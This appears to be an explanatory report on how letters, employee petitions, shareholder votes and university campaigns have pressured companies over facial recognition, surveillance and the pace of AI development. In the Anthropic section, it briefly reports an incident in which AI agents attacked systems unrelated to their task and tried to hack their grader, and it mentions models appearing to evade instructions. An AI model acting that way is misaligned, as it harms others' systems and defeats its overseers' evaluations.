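In *Gender Shades* (2018), the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It misclassified up to about a third of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Both companies worked on their software's accuracy after this criticism. Microsoft also asked governments to regulate facial recognition, and its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted the technology for officers' cars and body cameras.

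A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and protests spread across the country. On June 8, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On June 10, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, with exceptions for groups that look for trafficked and missing people. On June 11, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition technology to American police departments until the country had a national law governing it that was grounded in human rights.

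The three companies had faced very different amounts of pressure over two years, yet they moved in the same week. This suggests that the protests, followed by a rival's example, determined the timing. The earlier campaign probably determined what the companies gave up, because two years of published tests and letters had made facial recognition an obvious choice for a technology company that wanted to respond to anger about policing.

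Halting sales of facial recognition to police also cost the companies little. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments at the time, and IBM had little of the market. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the Washington County sheriff's office, Amazon's best-known police customer, was paying about $7 a month for Rekognition. Flock's largest customers are worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so a similar halt would cost it far more.

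The commitments have lasted, but they are narrower than the 2020 headlines suggested. In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice, but it covers only police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, so other work with Rekognition can continue. A Justice Department inventory that became public in early 2024 listed an FBI project to search images and video with Rekognition for things such as weapons and nudity. In 2024 Microsoft barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM signed a contract with the British government in 2023, worth about £55 million, for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was not the general-purpose software it had given up.

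At least one police user, Washington County's sheriff, suspended use of Rekognition after Amazon's announcement. Orlando had already dropped its trial in 2019 after technical problems. Police elsewhere mostly used other suppliers and could carry on. Clearview AI said publicly that it would stay in the business, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. Baron's theory of private politics predicts this kind of displacement.

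### Letters asking laboratories to stop

Some requests concern the development of AI rather than its use by a particular agency. The best known came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

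No leading laboratory agreed to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing existing plans rather than complying with the letter. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier. Google is a clearer case, because it announced in May, within the proposed six months, that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

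Governments did more than the laboratories. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, a requirement that ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The next month Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. The letter helped make the subject respectable, but it is very hard to say how much it added, because ChatGPT's sudden popularity had already alarmed governments and the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021.

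The institute tried again in October 2025, with a larger demand and a wider range of supporters. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama and Biden. The statement later passed 100,000 signatures.

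That statement named no company and set no deadline. Two weeks after it came out, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build superintelligence that would stay under human control. Meta had already named its AI division Superintelligence Labs. The statement may have helped show politicians that people on both the right and the left were worried, but it did not get the companies to change what they were doing.

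Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea behind the 2023 request "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. The signatories could answer that a company with this view will always find such a request too early, until the models are powerful enough to be dangerous. Amodei does, however, name a point at which his answer changed.

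### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is the closest any leading laboratory has come to doing what the 2023 signatories wanted.

Anthropic did not give an outside request as a reason for its six-week pause in pretraining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of the model's alignment. He adds that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that the company "undertook it proactively" (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In the same essay, he calls stopping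 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", rejecting what the Future of Life Institute had asked for, though the company had done a small, temporary version of it.

A request from inside the industry more plausibly had some influence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to a recent security incident at OpenAI. Its headline overstated the request, because the letter did not ask any company to slow down.

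Amodei's September essay took its title from the employees' phrase and linked to their statement. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the OpenAI incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, then tried to hack the program that was grading them. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favorably. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators and that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps across the industry.

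Employees can pressure a company by withholding their labor, which petitioners cannot do. Amodei writes in the November essay that when Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that candidates may cite a practice because they think it will please Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false idea of what engineers care about, though they might still copy the practice.

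A company's stated reasons are not proof of its real ones. Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants much stronger measures, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and at other times is forced to act by pressures outsiders can't easily see. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei first called for a slower pace, and a leader loses less than its rivals if everybody slows down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The internal training schedule from before the decision would show whether it had planned to, and the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to see that schedule.

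The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company had joined the stock market 11 days earlier and that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have driven the price. The article also says that watchdogs had for years urged the industry to slow down, and that the pressure grew in recent months after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. That pressure plausibly contributed to the delay, which again suggests that incidents influence companies more than letters do.

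METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Even a complete six-week halt, about 12 percent of a year, would therefore have offset only a small part of that acceleration, and Anthropic halted only one stage of work on one model. Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But such a small gap also means competitors can do much of the work Anthropic postpones, which is a form of displacement. Amodei also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. On the outcome scale, the delay counts as changed terms at one company, for now.

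### The cases side by side

The table leaves out private requests. The results it lists are the changes that followed each request, whether or not the request caused them.

| Case | Who asked | What they could withhold | Result | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in Austin, 2025 | A school district | Nothing Waymo needed | No change to hours; changed settings after federal pressure | None, since the cars stayed |
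| Mobile Fortify, 2025 | Four senators | Votes, from the minority | No change | None; ICE extended access to local police |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Employees and rights groups, with a press investigation | Employees' labor | Microsoft ended some services to one unit | Likely; the unit reportedly planned to use another cloud |
| Facial recognition sales, 2018–2020 | Civil rights groups, researchers, employees, investors | Labor and investment, neither on a large scale | Three suppliers limited sales; at least one police use ended | Extensive; police kept buying from other suppliers |
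| Pause letter, 2023 | More than 30,000 signatories | Little, apart from some researchers' own work | No change at the laboratories | Not applicable |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | More than 100,000 signatories | Little | No change at the laboratories | Not applicable |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Their labor | Outside evaluators and a training delay at Anthropic, for which Amodei gave other reasons | Possible; competitors can keep training |

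## Shareholder votes and investor engagement

Some of the people who pressed Amazon over facial recognition and Microsoft over its work for the Israeli military owned shares in those companies. Unlike a school district or a senator, they had the right as shareholders to put a question on the company's ballot for the other shareholders to vote on.

### What shareholders can and cannot do

An investor who dislikes a company's contract with ICE can file a proposal, vote for someone else's, vote against directors, talk to managers in private or sell the shares. None of these actions cancels the contract. American state law puts the board in charge of running the company, so a resolution ordering it to drop a customer would usually be improper, and filers word their proposals as requests. Sister Susan Francois, whose Catholic order files several such proposals, told Global Sisters Report (2026)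 that even after a unanimous vote "the board doesn't have to do anything".

The requests are also modest. Most AI proposals ask for a report on some risk, such as how the company gets its training data or whether customers misuse its software. Even if a proposal passed and the board complied in full, someone would still have to decide to change how a police force or an army uses the system.

Votes on directors have more force, because many large companies require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign. Shareholders seldom deny a director a majority. Directors of companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly the whole American stock market, won 95.4 percent of the vote on average in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

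### Votes on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Nearly all AI proposals go to technology companies, and most go to Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that average support for AI proposals at these three companies fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The highest support in 2026 was 18.4 percent, for a proposal asking Amazon to report on how data centers and AI will affect its climate targets.

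A change in the mix of proposals, rather than declining investor interest in AI, probably explains most of the fall in average support between 2025 and 2026. Proposals that came up in both years did about as well the second time. Support for a report on the risks of AI training data went from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta and from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet, and support for Amazon's climate proposal slipped from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time, and some of the new ones got very little support, including one on water use at Alphabet that received 1.5 percent. The steeper drop from 2024 to 2025 is harder to attribute to the mix of proposals.

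*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 AI proposals across the American market, up from 12 in 2024. None won a majority, and median support was about 10 percent, which is ordinary for a proposal on a social question. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of the 334 proposals voted on in the year to June 2026 passed, all of them on corporate governance matters such as how shareholders elect the board.

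Advice from proxy advisers like Glass Lewis seems to affect shareholder votes. Cooley found that social proposals averaged 34 percent support when ISS, the largest such adviser, recommended them and 10 percent when it opposed them. But ISS may be recommending proposals that investors would have supported anyway.

### Founders who outvote everyone else

Some companies issue two or more classes of shares with different numbers of votes. At Meta, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares, which gives him 60.8 percent of the votes. At Alphabet, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.9 percent of the votes. In both cases the founders own less than a fifth of the company's economic value but can defeat any proposal by themselves.

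The official percentages therefore understate what other shareholders think. Neither company publishes results by share class, so anyone who wants the outside vote has to work it out. The 2026 proposal on AI data at Meta makes a good example. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the totals, and Mr. CorpGov, in *Meta AGM Results*, a blog on corporate governance, supplies Zuckerberg's share of them:

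| Votes on the AI data proposal | Millions |
|---|---|
| For | 504 |
| Against | 4,447 |
| Zuckerberg's votes | 3,419 |
| Against, without Zuckerberg | 1,028 |

Support among everyone else was 504 ÷ (504 + 1,028), or 32.9 percent, compared with 10.2 percent in the official count.

The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. Meta's totals support this assumption. The Class B shares present at the meeting carried 3,423 million votes, but only 504 million votes were cast in favor and 18 million were abstentions, so Zuckerberg's votes were almost certainly against.

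Zuckerberg holds 60.8 percent of Meta's votes, but he cast about 69 percent of the votes on this proposal because many outsiders did not vote. Dividing the 10.2 percent in favor by the 39.2 percent that outsiders hold gives 26 percent, which understates support among the outsiders who voted.

Support among Meta shareholders other than Zuckerberg was about three times the official figure, but two thirds of their votes went against the proposal, so it would have failed even without his votes. These shareholders were willing to oppose the board on other subjects. Without Zuckerberg's votes, 85.2 percent favored giving every share one vote, and only 44.6 percent supported the director John Elkann, who had missed more than a quarter of the meetings he should have attended.

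*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that the AI data proposal would have received 37.6 percent of the vote without the shares that carry ten votes each, assuming that their owners cast all of them against it.

### Proposals on surveillance and military work

Investors have asked several suppliers about the customers who use their systems to watch people or fight wars.

| Company and date | Request | Overall support | Support without insiders | What followed |
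|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2019 | Stop selling Rekognition to governments unless a review clears it | 2.4% | No estimate | A halt to police use 13 months later, during national protests |
| Amazon, May 2019 | Commission a study of Rekognition's risks | 27.5% | No estimate | The same |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services | Over 26% | No controlling owner | New procedures in June 2026, from an inquiry that began before the vote |
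| Palantir, June 2026 | Publish a human rights impact assessment | 13% | 56%, by the filers' estimate | Refusal |
| Thomson Reuters, June 2026 | Commission a human rights impact assessment | 3.7% | 15%, by the filer's estimate | A new ICE contract |

Palantir sells data analysis software to ICE and to armed forces. Its founders' special shares give them 49.999999 percent of the votes. A proposal filed by the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace received 13 percent of all votes. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), a group that works with the Sisters, celebrated this as a majority of 56 percent among outside shareholders. That figure is less certain than Meta's because it is correct only if insiders cast about 77 percent of all votes. If they cast 72 percent, outside support was 46 percent. Even so, support near half is very unusual for a social proposal.

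The sisters' proposal did not persuade Palantir, which says that binding confidentiality agreements prevent it from doing the assessment. They filed the proposal again in October 2026. In February, the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, sent on behalf of pension funds with about $311 billion, had already asked the board for an independent review of the company's work for ICE.

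Thomson Reuters sells investigators a database of personal records called CLEAR and has supplied ICE with license plate data. Woodbridge, a private holding company, owns most of its shares. The British Columbia General Employees' Union, a small shareholder, has campaigned over the ICE contracts since 2019 (LawNext, 2026). The Tyee (2026) reported the result of the 2026 shareholder vote and the union's estimate of how independent shareholders voted. A company spokesperson told CP24 (2026) that the outcome reflected shareholders' confidence in the board. Three months later, ICE gave the company a contested surveillance contract (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*).

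The union's side had earlier won a concession from Thomson Reuters. The company had pointed to its Trust Principles, a code written to protect the integrity of its news, as a guide for its AI products. After shareholders objected, it acknowledged that the code was unsuited to human rights risks and declared itself aligned with the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. This account comes from shareholders who filed a later proposal, which the investor network PRI hosts on its website. Thomson Reuters went on leasing CLEAR to ICE, so the concession counts as a promise on the outcome scale.

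Microsoft made the clearest concession, without a vote. In 2021 religious investors filed a proposal about the company's sales to police and immigration agencies. They withdrew it after Microsoft agreed that October to commission an independent human rights assessment. The law firm Foley Hoag later published an assessment of the cloud and AI products that Microsoft licenses to American law enforcement. It did not cover foreign armies, though the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was building its archive of phone calls on Microsoft's servers during the same period.

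### Do boards pay attention to low votes?

People who file shareholder proposals often say a proposal doesn't need to pass to influence a board. Katie McCloskey of Mercy Investment Services, which invests for a Catholic order, told Global Sisters Report that "board members are watching" low votes, and that she had seen boards act many times on proposals that never won a majority.

Francois makes a good argument that the voting record leaves out companies that gave way early. She explained that her order files a proposal only when private talks break down, and that filers withdraw a proposal if the company then agrees to what they want. The companies left in the record are those that refused. Anyone who looked only at votes would miss Microsoft's concession in 2021.

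But if votes inform boards, a company should act after the vote, and a bigger vote should lead to more action. The cases above don't fit either prediction very well.

Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition in 2020, a year after a shareholder proposal to end government sales won 2.4 percent of the vote, but that year's protests explain the timing better than the vote does. Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services more than two months before its December 2025 shareholder vote. Alphabet created a risk committee in October 2025 and then cited it as a reason to reject a 2026 proposal on AI oversight. The committee predates the vote on that proposal, but it may have been a response to investors' earlier complaints.

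The largest outside vote, at Palantir, met a flat refusal, possibly because founder control leaves the board with little to fear from outsiders. Microsoft is a better test of whether the size of a vote matters because it has no controlling owner. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that Microsoft's June summary of its inquiry explained neither the inquiry's methods nor its specific findings. The value of the Microsoft shares behind the proposal has grown from $80 million to more than $300 million, and shareholders vote on it again on December 8, 2026. A clear rise in support followed by a fuller report would be decent evidence for McCloskey's side.

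*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), an appeal to Congress to protect shareholder proposals, cites better numbers. In one study, passing a governance proposal raised a company's share price by 1.3 percent. The right of shareholders to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot spread from six companies to about 800 after investors campaigned for it. These are good reasons to think that governance votes matter. However, these proposals differ from an AI proposal that gets 10 percent of the vote and threatens a government contract, because many of them won majorities and companies lost no customers by adopting them.

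### The rule that puts proposals on the ballot

Shareholders can do any of this cheaply only because of Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It requires a company to print a qualifying proposal in the materials it sends to all shareholders. Someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years may file one. The rule lists grounds for leaving a proposal out, and the SEC's staff used to tell companies whether it agreed that they applied. In 2019, for example, the staff refused to let Amazon drop the Rekognition proposals.

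In November 2025 SEC staff stopped answering nearly all company requests for assurance that they could exclude shareholder proposals, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown. Zepralka and colleagues found that companies did not then exclude proposals at a materially higher rate, probably because they feared lawsuits. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) reports that a federal court forced at least one company to put a proposal back and that several other cases ended in settlements.

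Amazon was an exception. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals, but SEC staff agreed to only five, and four of the others went to a vote. In 2026, when SEC staff were no longer reviewing such exclusions, it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot.

On September 16, 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has kept states from developing their own law. State law and each company's bylaws would then decide whether shareholders can get a proposal onto the ballot. McRitchie objects that the SEC counted about $39.6 million a year in savings to companies but put no value on any benefit. Comments closed on November 20, and a final vote could come before the 2027 round of annual meetings. In *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and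 Gambetta, 2026), experts said that lawsuits could delay the change, while investors feared a race to the bottom between states. Texas already lets companies require a filer to own $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the shares. Cooley found that more companies sought to leave Delaware for Texas in 2026 than for any other state.

Even the existing rule may end the most popular AI proposal. A company can leave out a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if the latest vote was below 15 percent. The AI data proposal has now had two votes at both Meta and Alphabet and cleared 15 percent at neither, although it would have done so easily without the founders' votes. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as eligible to return in 2027, but the 5 percent bar that it passes applies only after a first vote.)

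A few investors have bargained for the right to file proposals. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft will keep accepting proposals whatever the SEC does. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) attributes this to a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that also filed the AI data proposals and has made the same demand of Oracle. The settlement required little of Microsoft, but it is a real change won by a small shareholder.

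### Private engagement

Large investors do most of their persuading in private meetings. The best-known study of these efforts is *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, which uses the internal records of one large asset manager. Between 1999 and 2009, the manager made 2,152 attempts to change environmental, social or governance practices at 613 American companies, and it met its goal in 18 percent of them.

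Dimson and colleagues found that a company's shares outperformed comparable shares by about 7 percent in the year after investors began a successful attempt to change the company, and showed no such gain after a failed attempt. They also found that attempts were more likely to succeed when the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change, and that working with other investors helped on environmental and social questions.

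An 18 percent success rate is far better than the record of AI proposals, but the two are hard to compare. The asset manager chose its targets, presumably avoiding hopeless cases, and judged its own success. Companies that were about to do well may also have agreed more readily, in which case the engagement did not cause the gain. None of the goals concerned AI, and many would have been easier to grant than a request to give up a military customer.

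American regulators have since made it harder for investors to press companies in private. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company can file a short disclosure form if it isn't trying to influence control of the company. Zepralka and colleagues describe how SEC guidance of February 2025 cast doubt on whether an investor that presses management can still use the short form, which led many index funds to change how they talk to companies. If the shareholder proposal rule is also repealed, smaller investors will lose the threat of filing a proposal, which helps them get meetings with management.

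### A coalition for AI principles

Since 2022, the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, has coordinated a group of investors that asks technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI and explain how they apply them. By its count, in 2023 roughly 50 of the 200 companies it tracks had published principles, and a year later roughly 70 had.

Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had just made AI a subject for boards and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. A fair test would compare the companies the investors approached with similar ones they did not.

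The count also covers documents rather than changes in how companies deploy AI, and so far no company is publicly known to have withdrawn an AI system because of the coalition. Thomson Reuters, for example, has published data and AI ethics principles, but the shareholders who filed that proposal point out that it leases CLEAR to ICE. Principles might matter later if employees or reporters can use them to hold a company to its word, as they did with Microsoft's terms of service in the Unit 8200 case.

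### Selling, and the South African precedent

Some investors stop trying to persuade a company and sell their shares. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its Palantir shares in the months before the 2026 vote. The divestment formula predicts that the sale would have almost no effect on Palantir's cost of capital, and ABP gave up its vote on the sisters' next proposal.

Supporters of divestment usually cite South Africa in its defense. In the 1970s and 1980s, universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business there under apartheid, and around 200 American companies left. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan tested the financial effect in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), using event studies, which measure how far a share price moves around an announcement beyond what the wider market's movement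 would predict. Announcements of sanctions, pension fund divestment and corporate withdrawals had little visible effect on the companies involved or on South African markets. They concluded that investors seem to have treated the boycott as a "sideshow".

Other event studies of the companies that withdrew have conflicting results. In 1997, Judith Posnikoff found that their shares rose on the news, while Peter Wright and Stephen Ferris found that they fell. The results can depend on which companies a researcher includes and what else those companies announced that week. None of the studies found losses large and consistent enough to force companies to withdraw on their own.

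Share prices are also a poor measure of whether the campaign achieved its purpose. The campaign kept apartheid in American newspapers, and Congress imposed sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto. Event studies cannot measure how much the campaign contributed to that vote. Lenders may have done more direct damage than shareholders, because a loan that a bank refuses to renew has to be repaid, while selling a company's shares takes no money out of it. Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its South African loans in 1985, other banks followed, and the government had to suspend repayments on much of its foreign debt.

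Some companies' products stayed on sale in South Africa after the companies left. General Motors sold its South African business to local managers in 1986, and the new owners kept building GM cars under license.

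## University pledges, withdrawn datasets and blocked crawlers

Universities were among the investors that sold shares over apartheid. They can also withhold cooperation and data from the companies and agencies that build or use AI. A university decides what its campus police install, which software it buys, which companies its laboratories work with and which datasets it publishes. It cannot control what city police install or what a company does with data it has already downloaded.

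### Pledges against facial recognition

In early 2020 the digital rights group Fight for the Future and Students for Sensible Drug Policy pressed American universities to renounce facial recognition. Their clearest success was at UCLA, which had begun work in 2018 on Policy 133, a plan to centralize campus policing data such as camera feeds. According to Fortune (2020), UCLA was on course to become the first major American university to use facial recognition for large-scale surveillance.

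UCLA students objected to the university's facial recognition plan during a comment period in June 2019 and again at a town hall the following January. Campus Safety's *UCLA Drops Plan to Use Facial Recognition Technology on Campus* (2020) also describes a test on more than 400 photographs of UCLA athletes and staff, in which the software wrongly matched 58 people with mug shots. A stricter confidence threshold might have produced fewer errors, as Amazon said of the ACLU's similar test on members of Congress. In February, UCLA's administrative vice chancellor, Michael Beck, wrote to Fight for the Future that the university would drop the plan. In the letter, quoted in Biometric Update's *UCLA says it will not use CCTV facial recognition on campus*, he called the benefits "limited" and "vastly outweighed by the concerns of the campus community".

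The pressure was probably the main cause here. Beck gave the objections as a reason, and no regulator seems to have stepped in. But the objectors who mattered most were UCLA's own students, whose good opinion the university needs.

Most of the other pledges required much less change. Fight for the Future's *New Scorecard Shows Which Colleges are Using Facial Recognition* (2020) covered nearly 100 campuses. Forty-five said they did not use the technology and had no plans to, and more than 30 did not answer or refused to comment. By March the number of colleges disavowing it had passed 60, according to *College students are leading the fight against facial recognition* (2020). The campaigners said few American colleges used facial recognition, so most of these universities had no system to give up. The scorecard credited the University of San Francisco with abandoning a program, but the university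 had done so in 2016.

A university that says it has "no plans" to use facial recognition also hasn't promised to avoid it. George Washington University's spokeswoman made this explicit, saying there was "no way to predict the future". Times Higher Education's *US universities reject campus facial recognition systems* (2020) reported that about a dozen institutions had committed to not using the technology as of that January, and that vendors still thought its spread was inevitable.

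Within weeks, a leak provided an accidental check on the pledges. Columbia University had told Fight for the Future that it had no facial recognition on campus and no plans for any. In February 2020 the client list of the face search company Clearview AI leaked, and Fight for the Future (2020) found Columbia on it. This doesn't prove that Columbia lied, because Clearview gave free trials to individuals, and one employee could have put the university on the list without telling anyone. The campaigners also made mistakes. Nearly all the colleges that answered questions from The College Fix, a student news site, said the campaign had wrongly named them as users.

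The pledges were narrow, and nobody seems to have audited them since. Biometric Update's *The Man’s still watching college kids, now with biometric surveillance* reports EFF's finding that more than 200 universities had bought 250 surveillance tools, from drones to software that monitors social media. EFF also found that some campuses used biometric software to decide who could eat in the cafeteria, and that license plate readers bought for parking often fed data to the police.

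A campus pledge also doesn't restrict the software that outside agencies use. After a clash at Columbia in 2024, New York police wanted to identify a pro-Palestinian protester. Their own rules barred them from using Clearview, so they asked a fire marshal to run the search on the fire department's account, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Police used Clearview AI facial recognition tool*. Columbia's 2020 statement did not apply to that search, just as Austin's ban did not apply to police in Leander.

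### Plate readers on campus

Cornell and the University of Florida were among the 45 universities that disavowed facial recognition in 2020. Both later had Flock cameras, a different technology, and students at both universities became involved in the same argument about them.

Whitford (2026), in *Students Push Colleges to “De-Flock*, reports that colleges increasingly signed with Flock after the pro-Palestinian protests of 2024, and that a recent study identified at least 150 institutions with plate readers. A national coalition of students, faculty and labor groups set out in 2026 to remove Flock from campuses, starting with 75 that it could identify as customers, according to The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of the Deportation Wars*. The known outcomes so far are mixed:

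| Institution | Outcome | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Terminated its contract | August |
| Arizona State | Kept its cameras after the city of Tempe dropped Flock | August |
| Emory | Removed a dozen cameras and did not renew | September |
| Penn State | Ended a pilot on its main campus | October |
| Cornell | Did not renew and said it would remove the cameras | October |
| Elgin Community College | Asked Flock to take six cameras down; Flock refused | Reported in October |

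Four exits out of 150 institutions is under 3 percent, though this list probably misses some. Students were not solely responsible for these exits either. *Stanford drops Flock cameras amid national backlash* (Sheyner, 2026) places Stanford's decision in a wave of exits that included dozens of cities that month, and neighboring Mountain View had left in February. *Penn State scraps Flock cameras on campus* (Danahy, 2026) describes a university that let an agreement lapse after trying the cameras, which is an easier decision than removing a system that officers have relied on for years.

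Emory is the better case for student influence, because a coalition of students and employees had spent the spring and summer holding protests, petitioning and running teach-ins before the cameras came down. Campaigners told Capital B, a news organization, that at least seven outside police departments had access to Emory's plate data. They regard seven as a minimum because Emory had refused their records request. The university's spokeswoman did not mention the campaign, but she said the decision "retains institutional control over our safety infrastructure", which addresses a concern close to the campaigners' own.

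The case of a college in Elgin, near Chicago, suggests that a university may not fully control even its own grounds. The college hired Flock in April 2025, then changed its mind to protect immigrant students, but Flock refused to remove its cameras, according to Slashdot's *A College Told Flock to Remove Its Cameras. The Company Refused* (2026), which relays reporting from the Chicago Sun-Times. The fullest account of what followed is an AI-written digest of the original reporting, ClawBeat's *A college told Flock to remove its cameras. The company refused* (2026), so the details need some caution. According to the digest, the college offered to pay for the rest of the contract term, but Flock owned the equipment. Staff reportedly covered the cameras with trash bags, and workers in unmarked vehicles kept removing the bags until the contract ran out.

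The Spartan Echo's *Norfolk State’s campus is encircled by license plate readers* (2026) reports that the readers around the Virginia university belong to the city and are the subject of a federal lawsuit. The university therefore cannot remove them. In Tempe, the city shut its system down and will not look for another supplier, but Arizona State University's police kept theirs, according to The State Press' *Flock cameras to remain on ASU campus* (2026). The university's cameras can therefore still record drivers in Tempe.

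### Research partners

Universities can also stop working with a company. The best-known AI case is MIT's break with iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company that Human Rights Watch had linked to police voice collection in Xinjiang. MIT's computer science laboratory began a five-year collaboration with the company in 2018, but MIT ended it in February 2020. Wired reported the decision that April.

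MIT ended its partnership with iFlytek after the United States government had acted against the company. In October 2019 the Commerce Department cited abuses in Xinjiang and put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts what American organizations may export to a company. MIT had also tightened its review of projects involving China earlier that year, but the timing suggests that the federal listing, which had legal force, had a lot to do with its decision. Several universities also stopped taking money from Huawei in 2019, while American prosecutors were pursuing that company.

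MIT's break with iFlytek made no visible difference to how Chinese police used speech recognition. The company stayed in business and released a large language model in 2023. A company of that size has its own researchers, and MIT publishes most of its work openly. The break did keep MIT's name and staff out of iFlytek's work, which may be all the university wanted.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

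A university may come to regret releasing a dataset. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking across Duke University's campus, which researchers used for person re-identification, or matching pictures of the same pedestrian from different cameras. The team broke the terms of Duke's ethics approval by filming outdoors and releasing the footage without protections. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, scraped from the web without their consent. Its users included militaries and the Chinese surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*.

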